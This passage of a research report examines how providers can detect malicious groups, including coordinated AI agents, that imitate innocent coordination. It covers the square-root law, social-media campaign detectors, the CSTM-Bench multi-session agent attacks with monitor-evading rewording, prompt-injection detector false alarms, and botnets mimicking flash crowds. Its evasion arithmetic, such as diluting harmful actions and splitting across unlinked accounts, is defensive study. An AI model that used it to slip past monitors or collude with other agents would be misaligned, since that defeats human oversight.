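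For observations that really are independent, Pinsker's inequality gives the link between the length of a record and the distance between malicious and innocent groups. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how well a single observation distinguishes two distributions. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to an observation, and averages this over observations from the first distribution. KL is 0 only if the distributions are identical. Over n independent observations it adds up to n × KL, and so

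TV ≤ √(n × KL / 2)

As long as the right-hand side is small, no detector can do much better than guess. The inequality only sets an upper limit on detection, so it does not prove that a detector will eventually succeed. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) cites a result that does, the Chernoff–Stein lemma. If the false-positive rate is fixed at a low level, the best detector's chance of missing a malicious group shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−n × KL) in a long record, so for any KL above 0 that chance approaches 0 as the record grows.

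The table shows this for an imitation with a tiny flaw. Each action gets a score that follows a bell curve, and the malicious group's scores average 0.02 standard deviations too high, so KL is 0.0002. The last column assumes a threshold that flags one innocent look-alike in 1,000.

| Independent actions observed | Pinsker's limit on TV | Actual TV | Malicious groups caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
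| 10,000 | 1 (no limit) | 0.68 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 (no limit) | more than 0.99 | 99.9% |
| any number, perfect copy | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

The flaw is practically invisible after 100 actions, but after 100,000 the provider catches nearly every group that has it. If a group copies normal coordination perfectly, even years of observation don't make it easier to spot.

### The square-root law

An adversary can respond to a longer record by making a smaller share of its actions harmful. The largest share that avoids detection follows from a result that Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved for radio. In their setting, a sender wants to message a receiver without a listener, the warden, noticing that anybody is transmitting. The warden hears background noise and knows its usual strength.

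Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, explain the square-root law of covert communication without the full proof. Over n time slots, the total energy of the noise is proportional to n, but its chance fluctuations are proportional only to √n. The sender hides a signal inside those fluctuations, so the signal's total energy, and the number of bits it carries, can grow only with √n. If the sender attempts more, either a simple power meter will detect the signal or the signal will be too faint for the receiver to read reliably.

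Data packets are a closer parallel to the actions of agents. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) considered a sender who slips extra packets into somebody else's traffic. The warden cannot tell who sent a packet but knows the statistical pattern of normal timing. In a stream of N legitimate packets, the number of extra packets that stay hidden grows only with √N. If the sender inserts more, the warden can almost surely detect the insertion in a long stream.

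The same reasoning applies to a malicious group that mixes harmful actions with normal ones. Let s be the share of its actions that are harmful, and suppose that innocent agents sometimes do similar things. When s is small, KL per action is roughly proportional to s², so halving s makes each action about a quarter as revealing. Over n actions, the total evidence is roughly proportional to n × s². To keep that total constant as n grows, the group has to reduce s in proportion to 1/√n. The number of harmful actions, n × s, then grows in proportion to √n.

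For example, suppose innocent groups average 10,000 file requests a month, with a standard deviation of 100, as they would if the requests were independent. A malicious group that adds 100 harmful requests raises its total by one standard deviation. A threshold that flags one innocent group in 1,000 would catch it about 2 percent of the time. Over a record of 1,000,000 requests, the standard deviation is 1,000, so the group can add 1,000 harmful requests with the same chance of being caught. The record is a hundred times longer, but the group can hide only ten times as many harmful requests, so their share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the group kept the share at 1 percent, its total would be ten standard deviations above the average.

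Some experimental support comes from steganography. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) measured how easily four detection methods found hidden messages of various lengths in files of various sizes, and the results closely followed a square-root law. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI agents.

A provider can tighten the limit on hidden messages by removing the effects of known causes before testing. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a warden that subtracts its best estimate of all public transmissions and tests the remainder. The length of the hidden message can still grow with √n, but it is also proportional to the variance of the remainder. If better records halve that variance, the sender can hide only half as much. A provider therefore benefits from combining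 this subtraction with long records.

### When the law breaks down

These proofs assume that the warden knows exactly what normal activity looks like and that normal activity does not change. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which the warden was unsure of the noise level. The sender could then hide a constant amount of information per time slot, so the total grew in proportion to n. The paper criticises that work for assuming the noise level that was worst for the warden, because a sender cannot count on it.

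Uncertainty of this kind can quickly cancel the benefit of a long record. Suppose the provider in the file-request example knows the normal level only to within 1 percent. Over 10,000 requests, that is an uncertainty of 100 requests, about the same as the chance fluctuations. Over 1,000,000 requests, it is 10,000, ten times the fluctuations. A malicious group could then hide up to about 10,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000, and watching for longer would not help. This is a serious problem for providers of AI agents because a new model or tool version can easily change normal behaviour by more than 1 percent. The provider has to keep re-estimating the normal level from groups it trusts, and conditioning on tool versions helps.

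An adversary may also be able to make normal activity less predictable. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists several settings in which hidden communication can grow in proportion to n. In some of them, a third party helps the sender by widening the range of signals the warden might observe.

The square-root law also assumes that the adversary imitates normal behaviour imperfectly. Bash and colleagues explain that in steganography, a sender with a complete statistical model of the innocent material can hide an amount proportional to n, while a sender without one can usually hide only an amount proportional to the square root of n, apart from a logarithmic factor. But they cite work in which the sender learned the model from the innocent material and was not bound by this limit. A long record can therefore also help an adversary who can use it to study normal behaviour.

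Researchers disagree about which of these cases is realistic. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt" because other reasonable models allow capacity to grow in proportion to n. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* answers this kind of objection by arguing that neither side knows complex material such as digital media perfectly, so perfect hiding is unlikely in practice. The same seems true of agent traffic, at least when an adversary has to invent its normal actions instead of relaying real customers' requests.

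A harmful action that innocent agents never take can expose a group the first time it happens. The square-root limit applies only to harmful actions that resemble actions innocent agents also take. It limits the number of harmful actions rather than the damage they do, and one large fraudulent payment may be worth more to an adversary than 1,000 small ones.

Finally, the provider has to know which accounts belong together. Suppose an adversary spreads 1,000,000 actions over 100 sets of accounts that the provider cannot link. Each set has a record of only 10,000 actions, in which the adversary can hide 100 harmful ones. It can therefore hide 10,000 in total, compared with 1,000 if the provider could link all the accounts. Replacing accounts regularly has the same effect, because each new account starts with an empty record. The provider might still notice a shift in its overall traffic, but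 innocent accounts would dilute the shift, and the provider would not know which accounts to act against. Payment records or other evidence that links accounts can therefore help more than months of additional observation.

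## Detectors tested against innocent groups that coordinate

Experiments are needed to show whether a real detector can flag less than a fraction α/c of the innocent groups that coordinate and still catch malicious ones. These experiments need to include such groups among their hard benign cases, but few do. Earlier studies of social media often compared campaigns with randomly chosen accounts, which have little reason to act alike.

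### Ten state campaigns against Congress and Parliament

Vargas, Emami and Traynor ran the clearest test of this kind in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020). They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had removed as potentially state-backed, ranging from 60 to almost 24,000 accounts, with four legitimate communities: 527 accounts of the US Congress, 568 of UK members of Parliament, 818 of academics and other professionals in computer security, and 543 found by a random walk through who follows whom. The politicians are the harder legitimate groups to tell from a campaign, because they push shared messages and their staff may schedule posts in advance.

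The detector worked as follows.

1. For each community and each day, build six networks. One links accounts that retweet each other, with no time limit. The other five link accounts that did the same thing within a minute of each other: posted the same text, retweeted the same account, used the same hashtag, mentioned the same user or shared the same link.
2. Describe each network by seven numbers, such as how many accounts and links it has and how large its biggest connected cluster is. Six networks with seven numbers each give 42 features.
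3. Train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote (here 100), on the previous 60 days. Then have it label new activity as campaign or not, using either one day of activity or a whole week.

In the easier test, the classifier labelled new activity from campaigns and communities it had already trained on, while in the harder test it had seen neither the campaign nor the community before. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures and does not appear in the paper.

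| Test | Campaigns to communities | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups, weekly | 5 to 15 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.5% |
| Unseen groups, weekly | 5 to 15 | 0.602 | 0.877 | 0.709 | 19–29% |
| Unseen groups, daily | 5 to 15 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.671 | 14–21% |
| Unseen groups, weekly | 2 to 18 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.397 | 20–23% |
| Unseen groups, daily | 2 to 18 | 0.445 | 0.724 | 0.516 | 10–11% |

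To get the false-positive rate, one rearranges Bayes' rule for precision:

α = power × (1 − precision) / precision × (malicious cases / innocent cases)

For the best result on unseen groups, the false-positive rate is 0.58 (0.877 × 0.398 / 0.602) multiplied by the ratio of malicious to innocent cases. Vargas and colleagues state that ratio as 1 to 3, which gives a rate of 0.19. But they also describe choosing each test case at random, with a one-in-three chance of picking a campaign, which makes the ratio 1 to 2 and the rate 0.29. Both rates are approximate because the published precision and recall are averages over many days.

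If one community in 10,000 were a campaign, a provider watching 100,000 communities would have ten campaigns among them. At these rates, the classifier would catch about nine of them and flag between 19,000 and 29,000 innocent communities. Roughly one flag in 2,200 to 3,300 would be correct, a precision of 0.03 to 0.05 percent.

Testing on unseen groups raised the false-positive rate about forty- to sixtyfold, while recall fell only from 98 to 88 percent. Making campaigns rarer also lowered precision, from 0.602 to 0.283 in the weekly tests on unseen groups, although the false-positive rate stayed about the same.

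Some false alarms arose because members of Congress all reacted to the State of the Union address on 5 February 2019, and the classifier labelled their reactions a campaign. The address also lowered precision in the easier test, where the classifier had been trained on many examples from Congress. Vargas and colleagues then examined the ten days on which it most often mislabelled innocent communities. They could explain three by an event: the address, the president's declaration of a national emergency that month, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The other seven were quiet days with a little coordination of several kinds. Most errors in any single run fell outside the few days that the classifier consistently got wrong, so a provider could not have removed these errors by listing big events.

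For one date, Vargas and colleagues also checked which features the classifier relied on. It treated large, well-connected retweet networks as a sign of innocence, and clusters of accounts sharing the same link as a sign of a campaign. The retweet rule fits the legitimate communities in the test but may not fit others. The link rule may partly reflect how the data were recorded, since the campaign archives often contained shortened links while the communities' data contained full ones.

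The evidence has other limits. The 95 percent confidence interval for the precision of 0.602 is 0.562 to 0.641, but it only covers variation between repeated runs. The test included four innocent communities, and a fifth might have behaved quite differently. The classifier also received accounts already sorted into groups, whereas a provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. Vargas and colleagues concluded that such a system would be impractical because it would flag too much benign activity.

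### Later tests on social media

Detectors still transfer poorly between campaigns. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested three detectors, which judged accounts by their text, by how their posts spread, or by both. The test used archived campaigns, which were not responding to these detectors, and ordinary accounts with similar topics and activity. Mean F1 was between 0.84 and 0.92 when the training and test data came from the same state. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when they came from different states, because the detectors had mostly learned the habits of one state's operators.

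*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, by Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), illustrates how much the comparison group matters. They ran three standard coordination detectors on 32 campaigns, matching the accounts in each campaign with an equal number of control accounts that had discussed similar topics in the same period. Precision averaged 0.43 for the detector based on shared retweets, 0.46 for shared hashtags and 0.64 for synchronised activity. Flagging accounts at random would have given 0.50. The retweet and hashtag averages are low partly because those detectors scored zero on some campaigns. In nine other campaigns, the hashtag detector had an F1 of 0.67, the same as flagging every account.

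The same three detectors had a precision of 0.99 or 1.00 on a botnet of 1,140 accounts that posted text written by ChatGPT. Ariyarathne and colleagues attribute the difference to the campaigns' wider range of tactics. The choice of controls may also have contributed, because the botnet's controls were people from four unrelated datasets with no common reason to act together, while the campaigns' controls were discussing the same events as the campaigns.

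Ariyarathne and colleagues propose their own detector, which measures how much an account's behaviour changes from one session to the next. It reached an average F1 of 0.88 on the 32 campaigns. However, they tested it on each account after training it on all the others, including others from the same campaign. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, while campaigns differed from one another, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a new campaign or a new innocent community.

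Control accounts can make a detector's test results misleading. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) describes the collection that the 32 campaigns came from, in which the controls had used the same hashtags as the campaign. Some controls may be undetected spammers, so correctly flagging them would count as a false alarm. Popular hashtags also tend to select very active accounts, and individual controls were often active on different days from the campaign accounts. A detector might then separate the two groups by when they were active rather than by whether they coordinated.

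Adding suitable controls can overturn a finding. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* cites Pantè and colleagues (2025), who studied apparent coordination between different states' operations and found no statistical evidence of it once they included ordinary accounts in the analysis.

The platform also affects how suspicious a coordination signal is. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar et al., 2025) analysed 793,000 videos about the 2024 US election. Synchronised posting and identical sequences of hashtags revealed suspicious clusters, as they would on Twitter. Similar video transcripts and the use of features for building on other users' videos did not, probably because copying and remixing are normal on TikTok. In the terms used here, c is high for those signals. This evidence is indirect because the study had no list of known campaigns to check against.

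Other researchers treat coordination as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of wrongdoing. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated retweeting both in groups that looked like open civic organising and in groups that looked like influence operations. It recommends suspending accounts or reducing their reach mainly where there is separate evidence of harm, such as misleading claims. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for finding coordinated AI agents on a social network, likewise recommends measuring the effects of coordination and having a person review the evidence. These recommendations are consistent with Cinelli and colleagues' observation that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

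### Attacks spread over many agent sessions

Hard benign test cases for AI agents are newer. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of attacks that an adversary spreads over many sessions. Each step is meant to look like ordinary work, but the steps combine to cause harm. Every scenario gives the agent one of seven jobs, such as customer support or code review, along with written rules about what the agent may do, which determine what counts as a violation.

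The benchmark has 54 scenarios in three classes. Each of the 26 attack scenarios contains one attack hidden among innocent sessions. The 14 ordinary benign scenarios contain only routine work. The 14 hard benign scenarios are innocent but structured like attacks. They follow two patterns, with one version of each pattern for every job. One pattern is a long run of routine approvals that ends with a request to approve one more thing. The other splits an instruction between parallel agents, so the halves look coordinated only when somebody reads them together. In both patterns, everything the user finally asks for is allowed.

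Test cases of innocent coordination are hard to write. Azarafrooz designed six patterns but used only two, because an audit found that the other four led the text generator to produce scenarios that actually broke the rules.

Azarafrooz tested three ways of reading the sessions, all with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately and raised an alarm if any looked bad. The second read the full log of all sessions at once. The third, a bounded-memory reader, kept only the 50 entries that an automatic ranking scored as most important. Azarafrooz did not calculate confidence intervals, so the 95 percent intervals in the table were calculated from the published counts using the Wilson method, which is standard for small samples.

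| Reader | Attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary benign | False alarms, hard benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session by session | 26 of 26 (87–100%) | 3 of 14 (8–48%) | 9 of 14 (39–84%) |
| Full log | 23 of 26 (71–96%) | 0 of 14 (0–22%) | 7 of 14 (27–73%) |
| Bounded memory | 25 of 26 (81–99%) | 0 of 14 (0–22%) | 3 of 14 (8–48%) |

The full-log reader raised no false alarms in the ordinary benign scenarios, but it raised 7 in the hard ones, which was half the time. A test with only ordinary scenarios would have missed these errors. This is the study's firmest result, because the difference between 0 and 7 is large even for such small samples.

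The advantage of bounded memory is much less certain. If both readers were equally prone to false alarms and disagreed on only four of the hard cases, the fewest that counts of 7 and 3 allow, all four disagreements would still favour the same reader by chance one time in eight. The 14 cases also come from only two patterns, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Azarafrooz attributes the advantage to the long log, where innocent material makes the attack harder to notice, and reports that no log came close to filling the model's context window. But the bounded-memory reader also received its own instructions, which may account for part of the difference.

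The bounded-memory reader missed only one attack, in which several agents collude without any explicit agreement. The full-log reader missed it too. This attack is the closest in the benchmark to the subject of this report, but one scenario is very little evidence.

Azarafrooz then had another Claude model reword the attack sessions that the session-by-session reader had flagged, while keeping concrete details such as file names. After the rewording, the session-by-session and full-log readers missed almost half of the attacks they had caught before, and the bounded-memory reader missed about a quarter. The full-log reader did almost as badly as the session-by-session reader, even though the rewording had targeted only the latter. False alarms did not change, because Azarafrooz did not reword the innocent scenarios.

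All the data are synthetic, every reader and the rewriting model came from one model family, and nobody tuned the prompts. Azarafrooz, the only author, works for a company, Intrinsec AI, and the paper mentions a commercial version of the bounded-memory approach. Azarafrooz acknowledges most of these limits and advises treating every number as directional. The scenarios are published, but the code that generated them is not.

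### False alarms on ordinary text and on tool outputs

Tests of prompt-injection detectors suggest that a provider can't estimate false alarms from whatever innocent data it has at hand and must include hard benign cases. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a product name. The detectors screen everything an agent's tools return.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated fifteen of these detectors. To get tool outputs that were certain to be innocent, Liu ran the tool calls known to solve each task in two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker and no language model involved. The ordinary text consisted of 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and web pages. The table shows the share of innocent material that five of the detectors flagged at their default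 settings.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo tool outputs | τ-bench tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Choosing ProtectAI v2 over Qualifire Sentinel because it does better on ordinary text would be a serious mistake. ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69 percent of the innocent AgentDojo tasks, because tasks involve several tool outputs and a single flag can stop a task. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update.

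A detector can flag innocent data because of its format rather than anything suspicious in it. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, and it caught about as many injections as before.

Detectors that raised many false alarms on one of the two agent benchmarks tended to do so on the other (a rank correlation of 0.67). Detection rates were less consistent across benchmarks. With thresholds set to allow 1 percent false positives, PIGuard caught 95 percent of injections on a benchmark that partly overlapped with its training data, but 2 percent on AgentDojo.

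Liu tested single outputs rather than groups, so the study supports conclusions about group detectors only by analogy. Still, its results are fairly similar to those of Vargas and colleagues. In both studies, detectors handled innocent material well when it resembled their training data, but a provider could not have predicted their false alarms on other innocent material without testing them on it.

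### What a test of mimicry should report

The most important number is the false-positive rate among benign groups that coordinate, which can't be determined from the rate among all benign groups. Across all 28 innocent scenarios in CSTM-Bench, the bounded-memory reader raised false alarms on 11 percent and the full-log reader on 25 percent. Those figures apply only where half of all innocent activity looks like an attack.

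With separate rates, a provider can calculate what to expect for its own value of c. The table does this for the two readers, assuming that one scenario in 1,000 is malicious and that neither reader ever flags ordinary benign activity. The figures are based on only 14 hard cases, so they illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

| Share of innocent scenarios that are hard (c) | Overall false-positive rate, bounded memory | Precision, bounded memory | Overall false-positive rate, full log | Precision, full log |
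|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 8% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2% | 10% | 0.9% |

Hardly anyone knows c, so testers should report results for several values of it. A detector that looks useful when c is 1 percent can look hopeless when c is 20 percent.

A test should also report power at a fixed false-positive rate. F1 is not a substitute because it changes with the mix of cases, as the results for 5 to 15 and 2 to 18 campaigns show. Results at default thresholds are also inadequate, since two detectors may then have very different false-positive rates. Liu made detectors comparable by reporting detection at 1 percent false positives, but chose each threshold on the test data, which favours the detectors. In practice, a provider has to set the threshold on past data and apply it to new data, where Khilar found that false alarms can be far more frequent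 than intended.

The innocent groups in the test should come from many communities that the detector has never seen. The earlier provider, with α at 0.1 percent and c at 20 percent, can flag at most 0.5 percent of coordinating groups. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms on n independent cases, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.5 percent, the provider would need to test about 600 hard benign groups without a false alarm. Fourteen cases without a false alarm would only show that it is below about 20 percent. The groups also have to be independent. Six hundred groups of agents on the same schedule might count as only a few independent cases, and Vargas and colleagues had just four communities, however many days of activity they collected.

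A provider that cannot test its detector on every community could start with those that behave least like the ones it was trained on. Tian and Rizoiu developed a way to measure how differently two groups of accounts behave, using only their posting histories and no labels. Detectors trained on one group tended to do worse on the other when the difference was greater, with a rank correlation of −0.58. They suggest using the measure to choose which new groups to test first.

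Mislabeled control groups become a serious problem when the acceptable false-positive rate is this low. Suppose that one control group in 1,000 is an undiscovered malicious group, and the detector catches 80 percent of those. The test would count these correct flags as false positives, at a rate of 0.08 percent, which is most of the 0.1 percent allowed. Liu's approach of generating innocent data without an attacker avoids this. A provider could adapt it to groups by running harmless agents on shared schedules, prompts and news events in a closed environment. The provider would then know that the groups were innocent, but their agents' behavior might be less varied than that of real customers' agents.

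The attacks in a test need to be chosen as carefully as the innocent groups. Power measured on a fixed set of attacks is an average over those attacks, but a real adversary can choose which attack to use. Suppose a test set contains three kinds of attack in equal numbers, and the detector catches 95 percent of the first kind, 80 percent of the second and 20 percent of the third. The measured power is 65 percent. If adversaries notice which attacks succeed and switch to the third kind, actual power drops to 20 percent, even though the detector hasn't changed. Adversaries may also invent attacks that are not in the set.

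Test sets built from past campaigns are also biased because they contain only campaigns that somebody caught. Vargas and colleagues think that many more were probably still running on Twitter. If those are harder to detect, even the average is too high. Liu calls the measured detection rates upper bounds because an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower them. The rewording experiment in CSTM-Bench shows this effect directly, though the attacker adapted only its wording. A better test would let the attacker adapt to the detector within stated limits on, for example, how often it may try and what it knows, as Tian and Rizoiu do when they train simulated campaigns against their detector.

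The false-positive rate on hard benign cases does not have this weakness, because innocent groups are not trying to beat the detector. It also estimates how often the detector would catch attacks that perfectly imitate those cases, since it would flag both at the same rate. A detector that flags 3 of 14 hard benign scenarios would catch about 21 percent of attacks that perfectly imitated them, even if it catches 25 of 26 attacks in a fixed set. An adversary who knew which innocent groups the detector flags least could imitate those and be caught even less often.

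## Attack traffic that imitates a sudden crowd of visitors

A news story or a football match can send a website far more visitors than it can serve. Engineers call such a legitimate surge a flash crowd. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack overloads a site on purpose. The attacker usually floods the site with traffic from a botnet, a network of infected devices (bots) that the attacker controls remotely. In a flash-crowd attack, the bots request ordinary pages, so their traffic looks like a real flash crowd.

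Researchers have worked on this form of mimicry for more than twenty years. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) studied both kinds of surge and defined them by whether the requests were legitimate or malicious. Innocent surges are common. *Going Viral* (Wendell and Freedman, 2011) analysed thousands of flash crowds on a single network that delivers web pages for other sites.

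### Comparing streams of traffic

In 2012, Yu, Zhou and colleagues proposed checking whether traffic reaching a site by different routes is suspiciously alike (*Discriminating DDoS Attacks from Flash Crowds Using Flow Correlation Coefficient*). Their method runs on the routers at the edge of a network, such as an internet provider's, and starts when traffic to a server inside the network surges.

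1. At each router, count the packets addressed to the server in short intervals of, for example, 100 milliseconds. The resulting series of counts is a flow.
2. Divide each count by the flow's total, so that only the pattern over time remains. If one router counts 10, 40 and 10 packets and another counts 100, 400 and 100, both flows become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.
3. Calculate the correlation between every two flows x and y. Because traffic may take longer on one route than on another, try different time shifts k and keep the highest result.
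4. Mark a pair of flows as suspicious if its correlation reaches a threshold, and call the surge an attack if enough pairs are suspicious. With five routers there are ten pairs, so a rule that requires 60 percent needs six suspicious pairs.

The formula for step 3 is

correlation = Σ x[n] y[n + k] / √(Σ x[n]² × Σ y[n]²)

The method relies on botnets being much smaller than the crowds they imitate. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that a botnet had a few hundred to a few thousand bots online at any moment, whereas the official site of the 1998 football World Cup had hundreds of thousands of simultaneous visitors. To imitate 200,000 visitors, 2,000 bots would each have to send as much traffic as 100 people. The bots also usually run the same program, which sends packets as fast as it can, so their traffic has the same pattern on every route, unlike a real crowd's traffic, which mixes the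 habits of many people.

Yu and colleagues took their innocent traffic from the World Cup site's logs of two matches, Romania against Croatia and Argentina against England. They took two stretches of 1,000 seconds near the peak of each match. For the attack, two groups of machines in an isolated network ran Mstream, a real attack tool, for 60 seconds.

| Traffic compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
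| Two stretches of World Cup traffic, at least 500 intervals long | below 0.3 |
| Two attack flows with no delay and no other traffic | 1 |
| Two attack flows, ten times as strong as the other traffic | above 0.95 |
| Flows that each merge up to 60 delayed attack flows, twice as strong as the other traffic | above 0.86 |

A threshold of 0.3 would easily separate these flows. But the article gives only correlations, with no detection or false-positive rates, and the experiment was easier than the real task in at least two ways.

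The World Cup log came from a single server, so the experiment compared stretches of traffic from different times. In use, the method compares flows that arrive at the same time. When a team scores, visitors on every route may reload the page at once, which could push the correlation between legitimate flows well above 0.3. Yu and colleagues also do not describe any attempt to make Mstream's traffic imitate that of visitors. Their experiment therefore shows that the method recognises an ordinary flood, but it is weaker evidence that the method would recognise a disguised one.

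The World Cup scores are also hard to reconcile with the printed formula because it does not subtract each flow's average. With that formula, two unrelated flows that each average 1,000 packets per interval, with a standard deviation of 100, would score about 0.99. The actual calculation probably subtracted the averages, but the article does not mention this step.

Attackers might respond by varying how their bots generate traffic, which would make the flows less alike, but Yu and colleagues expect this to matter less than the number of bots. A botnet with about as many active bots as a flash crowd has visitors would be a more serious threat, because each bot could behave like one person and the flows would be no more alike than those of a real crowd. Yu and colleagues leave open whether anyone could assemble such a botnet, since antivirus software, security updates and time zones limit how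 many bots are online at once.

### When bots are as numerous as visitors

In *Fool me if you can* (2015), Yu, Guo and Stojmenovic concluded from a theoretical analysis that statistics cannot reveal a mimicking attack if the botnet has at least as many active bots as the site has active legitimate users. Their earlier paper, *Can we beat legitimate cyber behavior mimicking attacks from botnets?* (2012), had used the more cautious phrase "almost impossible".

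Their result relies on a semi-Markov model of browsing, in which the probability of each next page depends on the current page, and the time spent on a page can follow any distribution. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2011), in *Browsing behavior mimicking attacks on popular web sites for large botnets*, had already modelled browsing by how popular pages are, how long people pause and how many pages they visit. Traffic generated from that model closely resembled real traffic, and they expected existing statistical detectors to miss much of it.

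If an attacker has one bot for every visitor it imitates, each bot can follow the browsing model at a human pace. The bots and the real visitors then produce the same statistics, so the total variation distance between them is zero. If the attacker has fewer bots, some or all of them have to browse more than a single person would, and that difference can be detected.

For this second case, Yu, Guo and Stojmenovic recommend second-order statistics. A first-order statistic is an average, such as the mean number of requests per minute, and an attacker can match it by sending the right amount of traffic. Second-order statistics, such as variance and correlation, describe how values vary and how they relate to each other. The paper introduces a measure called fine correntropy and reports that it worked well compared with other measures, in simulations and on real data. In its standard form, correntropy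 compares two series value by value. Each pair gets a score, which is 1 if the values are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and correntropy is the average of these scores. A few extreme values therefore affect it less than they affect an ordinary correlation.

How many bots an attacker needs depends on what the detector records. If it only counts packets, one machine that simulates a hundred independent visitors can produce the same counts as a hundred people. A shortage of bots is detectable only if the detector also records which address or account sent each request.

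### Botnet sizes in 2025 and 2026

Yu, Guo and Stojmenovic thought botnet owners would usually find the condition hard to meet. That was reasonable when a botnet had a few thousand active bots, but it no longer holds for the largest botnets.

Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) estimates that the Aisuru botnet and its successor KimWolf control one to four million infected devices. American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted both in March 2026, along with two smaller botnets. TechRadar's *US and friends disrupt world's largest DDoS botnet* reports that the US Justice Department counted more than three million infected devices across the four. A larger network grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year, according to data from the security company Qrator Labs cited in TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive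 2Tbps attacks*.

These figures count infected devices, but the condition concerns bots active at the same time. Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* gives the closest available figure, an attack from 500,000 internet addresses that Microsoft attributed to Aisuru. An address is not exactly a bot, but the number is at least comparable to the hundreds of thousands of people on the World Cup site in 1998. The biggest sites may attract much larger crowds today, but a botnet of this size could easily outnumber a smaller site's visitors.

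The record attacks made little use of this ability to imitate a crowd. Root.cz's *Botnet AISURU/Kimwolf vytvořil rekordní DDoS útok o síle 31,4 Tbps*, a Czech report of figures from the internet company Cloudflare, gives a peak of 205 million web requests per second and a botnet of up to four million devices. Even if all four million devices took part, each would have averaged about 51 requests per second. A person opening a page full of images may trigger that many for a moment, but cannot sustain that rate.

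Imitating people would make such a botnet much weaker. If 500,000 bots each requested one page every 30 seconds, they would send about 17,000 requests per second, roughly 1/12,000 of the record. That could still overload a small site, but a company able to absorb the record attack would hardly notice it.

### Kill-Bots: tests and admission control

Operators can also defend a site without first determining what kind of surge it faces. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) describes Kill-Bots, a system that protects an overloaded web server in three ways.

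- It shows new visitors a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that people could solve and the programs of the time could not. A correct answer gives access for 30 minutes, with at most eight requests in progress at once. The limit stops an attacker from solving one puzzle and sharing the access among thousands of bots.
- It counts unanswered puzzles for each internet address and blocks the address after 32. Once it stops finding new addresses to block, it turns the puzzles off, so people who cannot or will not solve them can use the site again.
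- It lets in only a fraction of new visitors and adjusts this fraction every ten seconds to the server's load. This is called admission control.

A legitimate visitor who cannot solve the puzzle will usually give up for a while, so the blocking rule treats a client that keeps sending requests without solving it as a bot. The server does not need to recognise bots by their normal traffic. A bot can also give up to avoid being blocked, but then it no longer contributes to the attack.

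Kandula and colleagues simulated 25,600 bots on 100 machines across the internet. They simulated legitimate visitors by replaying traffic from two real websites, and assumed that only 60 percent of these visitors would solve a puzzle. When the bots sent 4,000 requests per second, admission control soon brought response times back to normal. Legitimate visitors received less data than usual until Kill-Bots had blocked the bots, but ten minutes into the attack the server was working almost as well as it would without one. Kill-Bots withstood attacks about a hundred times stronger than an unprotected server could.

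In the flash-crowd test, legitimate traffic rose from 300 to 2,000 requests per second for half an hour. Kill-Bots delivered almost twice as much useful data as the unprotected server and responded about a hundred times faster. It turned more visitors away at the start but properly served those it admitted, while the unprotected server kept accepting visitors and then failed to complete their requests. *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Flash Crowd Protection System* (Chen and Heidemann, 2003) describes an earlier use of admission control against flash crowds, adjusted according to how well the server was responding.

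Admission control alone is a poor defence against an attack because it admits requests at random. If bots account for 90 percent of new arrivals, they will also make up about 90 percent of those admitted. Kill-Bots relies on its puzzles and its list of blocked addresses to reduce that share.

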